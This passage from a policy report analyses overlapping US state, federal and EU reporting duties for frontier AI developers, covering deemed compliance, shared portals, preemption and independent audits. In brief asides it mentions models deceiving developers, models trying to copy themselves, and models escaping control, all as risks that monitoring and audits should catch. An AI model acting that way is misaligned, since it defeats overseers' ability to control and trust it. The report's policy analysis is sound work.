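The New York and Illinois laws offer an unusually good test of the effect of additional overseers. They repeat most of California's requirements, so the number of overseers will rise on January 1, 2027 while the content of most reports stays the same. Two other dates help to isolate different causes. The AI Office gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, when no new reporting duty took effect, and Illinois's audits will begin in 2028.

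A study could compare large developers with companies that the new laws affect less, such as frontier developers with under $500 million in revenue. For each release, researchers would collect:

- the hours that lawyers and safety researchers spent on each filing, excluding tests they would have run anyway
- the number of new tests, meaning tests that the developer did not run on its previous model or has substantially changed
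- the share of the risk analysis that the developer copied from its previous report
- the number of commitments specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had broken them
- any change to the model or its safeguards that staff can trace to a filing

The researchers would then compare how each group changed. Suppose new tests per release fall from 12 to 9 at the large developers and from 8 to 7 at the others. The estimated effect of the new laws is (9 − 12) − (7 − 8) = −2 tests per release. The subtraction removes the one-test decline that both groups shared, which might come from competition.

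The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause of thin reports | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Too many overseers | From January 2027, large developers spend more hours on filings and run fewer new tests than the comparison group |
| Competition | New tests fall in both groups, especially when a rival is about to release a model |
| Weak enforcement | Little changes in January, but reports improve after a first fine or as the audits approach |
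| Laws that require only procedures | Reports stay thin until a regulator specifies what they must contain |

If developers spend more hours on filings but do not run fewer new tests, the extra overseers are adding work without drawing effort away from safety. The effort model predicts fewer new tests only if the added overseers reward good filings.

The January change does not isolate the effect of duplication, because New York and Illinois also impose shorter deadlines for incident reports and higher fines for repeated violations, and New York has created an enforcement unit. Stronger enforcement might explain any improvement in reports, and it could also hide some of the harm from duplication. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by looking at when each state starts asking developers questions.

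A bigger problem is that the smaller developers in the comparison group have fewer staff and release different kinds of models, so their testing might have changed differently anyway. Researchers should check whether testing in the two groups was changing at similar rates before 2027. They could also compare models within one company, since the states' transparency reports cover only models above the compute threshold.

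There are also few companies to study. If a study included nine, five of them large developers, there would be 126 ways to divide them into groups of five and four. To meet the usual 5 percent standard, the difference between the actual groups would have to be among the six largest of those 126. Even then, the result would be suggestive at best, because the companies were not assigned to the groups at random. Researchers might learn more from interviews about particular filings than from the statistics.

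The use of AI could also distort the results. If models draft more of the reports each year, the hours staff spend on filings could fall even as the number of overseers grows. The study should record how staff used AI and how much time they spent checking its work.

Researchers can analyze old public reports at any time, but nobody can reliably reconstruct how many hours staff spent on a filing a year ago, so developers would need to start recording those hours before January. New York opened registration in November, so some preparation for the new laws has already begun, and even a December baseline would slightly understate the change. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so Illinois's audits might affect behavior early, during 2027.

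Researchers could use the same records to test for multiple accountabilities disorder if they also surveyed the overseers every few months. They could check whether a developer kept reassigning staff to deal with whichever overseer had complained most recently, while all the overseers became less satisfied.

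## Ways to make the duties fit together

Most proposals for coordinating frontier AI oversight would save developers work, but few would lead them to spend the saved time on reducing risk. Overlapping oversight can duplicate work, impose conflicting demands, reward paperwork, and leave gaps between overseers. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, usually because fewer people then examine the same model.

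| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | Possible cost in independent scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed compliance: meeting a federal standard counts as meeting a state's | Duplicated work | A state may stop receiving reports |
| Common template: every overseer accepts the same form | Duplicated work | Little, if overseers still ask their own questions |
| Single entry point: one portal sends each report to every overseer | Duplicated work and some gaps | Little, though one faulty portal could delay everyone |
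| Mutual recognition: the EU and the states accept each other's filings | Duplicated work | Nobody hears about incidents that only one side requires |
| Lead overseer: one authority investigates and shares its findings | Gaps | The others may rely on it too much |
| One federal law in place of state laws | Duplicated work and future conflicts among states | Fewer overseers, and no more state experiments |
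| Evaluators with direct access, and audits of safety | Rewards for paperwork | None directly, but few people can do the work |

### Deemed compliance

Deemed compliance is a rule under which meeting one authority's requirement counts as meeting another's. All three state laws include a version of it. In California and New York it covers only incident reports, so a developer would still owe both states its safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

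California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
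2. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to follow the federal document.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke it if the federal document no longer qualifies.

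The fourth step could make voluntary guidance binding. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that a federal agency might issue nonbinding guidance on reporting, which states could then accept. If a developer chose to follow that guidance in place of California's rules and then failed to do so, it would break state law.

The final text of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same procedure but adds that a developer relying on a federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report at the same time it reports to the federal authorities. This adds almost no work for the developer and keeps New York informed.

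California does not ask for a copy, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop hearing about incidents from any developer that switched to the federal standard. Those incidents might also be missing from California's yearly summary, which covers only reports the Office has reviewed.

Illinois offers developers more, but with an added condition. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that the state Senate passed, the emergency agency "shall" designate a federal standard, and a developer that meets it can satisfy the whole act. But the federal standard must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Morrison Foerster confirms that the signed law kept this condition, which California and New York do not have.

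No state appears to have designated a federal standard as of early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and there is no obvious standard to designate, because no federal law requires developers to report the incidents the states define. The EU Code could not qualify because all three states recognize only federal documents.

The reduction in reporting would be small anyway. In the 2028 example, the developer reports one incident to three states. If Congress required a federal report too, the developer would report to four governments. If California and New York then designated the federal rule, the developer could stop reporting to California, but New York would still require its copy, and Illinois would require its own report unless the federal rule came with audits.

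Under another provision of SB 53, the law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This gives a developer with federal contracts a clear ranking of its overseers. A clear ranking also helped keep the Dutch agencies steady. But the provision could let a federal agency free a developer from a state duty by writing a contract that conflicts with that duty.

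### The precedent of cyber-incident reporting

American companies have long complained about having to report the same cyberattack to several agencies. In a 2022 law, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to write a general reporting rule for critical infrastructure and to lead a council that would coordinate the existing rules.

The department published the council's findings in September 2023, in *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*. The report counted 45 federal reporting requirements in effect at 22 agencies and seven more proposed. It recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model deadline of 72 hours and a common form, and proposed studying a single portal. Agencies would keep their own rules and adopt the models where they could.

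The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed the general rule in April 2024. The rule would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already given another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable. The exception would apply only if CISA and that agency had signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and postponed the rule until at least May 2026.

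GAO's 2026 review found 48 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. GAO and the department may have counted differently, but these figures don't suggest that the number has fallen. The council could recommend a common form but could not order independent agencies to use it.

The overseers of frontier AI have even less in common, since they belong to different governments. However, the three states already define a critical safety incident the same way and request the same four facts on their forms, which was the hardest part for the cyber agencies to agree on. The states mainly lack a shared deadline and a shared place to send the form.

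In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law to create a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would file once to meet its reporting duties under five laws, including those on network security and data protection, and the portal would pass the report to each responsible authority. The authorities would keep their separate powers. The AI Act is not one of the five laws, so a frontier developer would still report serious AI incidents separately.

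### Templates, portals and recognition for AI

A common template would help most with the longest documents. The states already accept the same transparency report, but a developer still has to write a separate model report for the EU. If the template had a shared section on the model's tests and safeguards, the developer could write that section once and add whatever else each overseer needs.

The attachments matter because staff filling in a template know exactly what their audience wants, which encourages them to conform instead of thinking critically. Each overseer could add one question of its own and change it every year. California might ask how the developer tests its internal monitoring, while the AI Office asks about manipulation. The developer would do more work than with a single fixed form, but the overseers would learn more.

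A single portal for the three states would reduce the number of deliveries. With Illinois's extra duties, the developer in the 2028 example writes 20 documents and makes 28 deliveries. If it filed each state document once, through the portal, it would make 16 deliveries, seven to the AI Office and nine to the portal. It would still have to write all 20 documents. The states would also have to agree on a deadline for reporting incidents, or developers would file by the earliest one.

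A portal could also close some gaps between overseers, because its staff would see reports from every developer. But the staff would have to be assigned to compare the reports. If the portal only forwarded files, three offices would each assume that another had noticed any pattern in the reports.

Mutual recognition would go further, since one authority would accept a filing made under another's law. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, shows how this could work. A developer that had already written a similar safety framework could comply in any of three ways:

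- It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.
- It could let a federal agency test its models and publish information about the tests of released models.
- It could comply with another state's substantially similar framework.

Under the Illinois bill, a developer could gain protection from liability by agreeing to the EU's requirements, whether or not it had met them. The protection would cover disasters that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Illinois would grant it without any evidence of its own about the developer's models.

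Recognition is safest for safety frameworks, because the EU's requirements for them are mostly stricter than the states'. It would work badly for incident reports, because the EU and the states require reports on different events. If each side accepted the other's reports in place of its own, a developer that chose the states' rules would not have to tell anyone about a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, and one that chose the EU's rules might not have to tell anyone that a model had deceived it.

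### A lead overseer

A lead overseer would read the reports closely, question the developer and share its findings with the other overseers. This would address the gaps between overseers more directly than a portal, because one named body would be responsible for overseeing the developer as a whole. It would also spare developers from answering the same questions several times.

Of the states, New York has the broadest power to share information. Under the New York State Senate's text, the state's AI office, DIGIT, can send incident reports and internal-use summaries to any "other governmental entities" it chooses. The text also protects what DIGIT sends from disclosure under the state's public records law. California's SB 53 does not mention sharing the summaries. DIGIT could therefore act as a lead for the states fairly soon if it hired enough people who understand the models.

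European data protection law shows the main danger. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads the case, and authorities elsewhere in the EU can object to its draft decisions. Ireland's authority did not plan to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Other authorities objected, and in 2023 a board representing all of them made the Irish authority impose a fine of €1.2 billion.

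A lead overseer for AI would need a similar check. If the other overseers lost their power to question a developer or start their own investigations, they would miss whatever the lead missed. If they kept those powers but assumed that the lead was handling everything, the result might not be much better. As a safeguard, a different overseer could recheck a few of the lead's cases each year, without saying in advance which ones.

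### Whether one federal law should replace the state laws

The most ambitious way to simplify American oversight is for Congress to pass one law that overrides state laws. The Trump administration has pursued this, according to CSIS. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override existing and future state laws.

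Two attempts in Congress to block state AI legislation failed in 2025, including a proposed ten-year ban, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the administration can do much without Congress, because the Federal Communications Commission probably lacks the authority to override state AI laws.

Four proposals have shaped the debate since then. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They later introduced the FRONTIER Act as part of the same effort (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has her own framework. Politico published a fourth proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic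 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes the reaction.

| Proposal | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Override state laws on developing AI models for three years; state attorneys general would enforce the federal rules | Discussion draft, released June 4, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Put a Commerce Department official in charge; require licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Introduced July 23, 2026; referred to two House committees |
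| Cantwell framework | Set out a federal approach to frontier AI | Public by October 9, 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Override some state laws; let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked October 16, 2026; Anthropic plans to rewrite the wording on state laws |

Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. When Illinois passed its law, Crowell & Moring judged federal legislation unlikely in the near term. The New York and Illinois laws will therefore almost certainly take effect before any federal law does.

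#### The case for one rule

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the libertarian Cato Institute's response to Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws. Based on experience with other digital technologies, Londono calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

California and Illinois accept a version of this argument within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois bars its local governments from regulating frontier models. The same reasoning could favor one national rule over fifty state rules.

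A federal overseer would have other advantages. It could hire a single team of experts, while the states must compete with one another for the few people who understand the newest models. It could also see classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. And if state courts interpreted a federal threshold differently, a federal court would eventually settle the matter.

The case based on duplicated work is weaker, at least for frontier AI. If a federal law copied Illinois's requirements and replaced all three state laws, the developer in the 2028 example would produce 19 documents instead of 20 and make 15 deliveries instead of 28. A shared state portal would achieve almost the same result, with 20 documents and 16 deliveries, without removing any overseer.

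The three states have mostly copied one another's frontier AI laws without any order from Congress, so Londono's patchwork is more a forecast than a description of current law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it.

The duties may not stay aligned. On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight." If California moves from requiring reports to setting standards for the models themselves, other states may choose different standards, and the case for one federal rule would be much stronger.

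#### The case for letting states experiment

CSIS argues that states are testing approaches that Congress can later adopt or reject. For example, New York's first bill required outside evaluation, and California's bill added the requirement in July 2025, but both states removed it before their laws were final. Illinois then kept it. If Congress had copied California's law in 2025 and overridden other states' laws, Illinois could not have tried the requirement.

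States have also tested bad ideas with little harm. An earlier New York bill singled out models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. CSIS points out that developers could have escaped the rule by making small, dangerous models another way. New York dropped the idea, while Congress might have taken years to correct the same mistake.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The report presents California's law as a way to gather evidence for later federal policy. That is a reason for Congress to wait before settling on a rule, but not a reason to keep separate state laws forever.

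Safety groups worry most that a federal law would stop states from going further. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn the minimum set by current state laws into "a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it overrides. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress's inaction on lawmakers "captive to special interests."

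Parts of the draft are stricter than the state laws it would replace. It would allow penalties of up to $1 million per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A federal law need not be weaker than state laws, although safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft was, and compared it unfavorably with the main bill before Congress.

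The two House proposals also show that Congress can combine a federal overseer with state ones. The Great American AI Act would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, and the FRONTIER Act would let them ask to receive incident reports. Either arrangement would keep several officials who can act if the federal overseer does not, while giving developers fewer forms to fill in. Some risk of conflict would remain, because fifty attorneys general could interpret the same rule differently.

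On balance, the number of state laws is a poor reason to override them now. Congress would have a stronger reason if its own law required something the states do not, such as testing by a well-staffed agency. Until it is ready to pass such a law, the states could set up a shared portal and agree on a deadline on their own.

### Rewarding safety instead of paperwork

Harmonizing forms makes filing easier, but it does not change what developers have to do to win an overseer's approval, and a better form cannot reveal a flaw that developers never tested for. To change that incentive, overseers need to judge developers by different evidence.

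The state laws do not guarantee much of that evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify that a developer is keeping its commitments, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

#### Evaluators with direct access

When an evaluator tests a model directly, the developer does best with safeguards that work, or at least withstand the evaluator's attempts to break them, because the evaluator gives no credit for a well-written report.

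CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, already has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The EU Code goes further and requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe enough, or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

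The second exception could become important because few evaluators are qualified, and a developer might prefer not to search hard for one. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping a list of available evaluators, so that a developer would have to explain why none of them was suitable.

An evaluator with direct access learns trade secrets, so the developer will want to control what the evaluator publishes. In METR's recent work at Anthropic, for example, readers could see the conclusions but not most of the strongest evidence. One solution is to give the full evidence to a government overseer with a duty of confidentiality. The public would still have to trust that overseer, but would no longer have to trust only the developer.

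#### Audits of safety

Illinois's audits will check whether a developer follows its own framework, while a safety audit would test the framework's claims. If a developer says its monitoring would catch a model trying to copy itself, for example, the auditor could stage such an attempt and see whether the monitoring catches it.

Auditors could test a developer's specific claims about a model. This is more useful than certifying that the model is safe in general, which they could not do because no agreed test for that exists. A developer that expected its claims to be tested would have a reason to improve its safeguards, but also to make fewer claims. An overseer would therefore have to specify some claims that every developer must make.

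The FRONTIER Act would move partway toward making the duties fit together. Restrepo describes verifiers who would continually assess the largest developers' governance, monitoring and risk mitigation. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, so it could remove careless ones. Anthropic's draft would not require a license, which would let more evaluators take part but give the government less control over their quality.

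An audit's result also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bars conflicts of interest and payment that depends on the findings, according to Morrison Foerster. But the developer still picks the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects how truthfully they report. Industrial plants there usually hired their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some plants for a different system, in which they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their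 emissions.

Pollution is much easier to measure than the chance that a model escapes control, so the effect on AI audits might be smaller. But the method would be easy to copy. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. The states could collect auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors themselves.

Developers have fought required outside evaluation, but their opposition may be softening. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its audit requirement, and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws. Developers might be more willing to accept tougher audits if the forms were also simplified. If a shared template saved a safety team 100 hours a year, overseers could ask the team to spend some of that time helping an auditor chosen by someone else try to defeat its safeguards.
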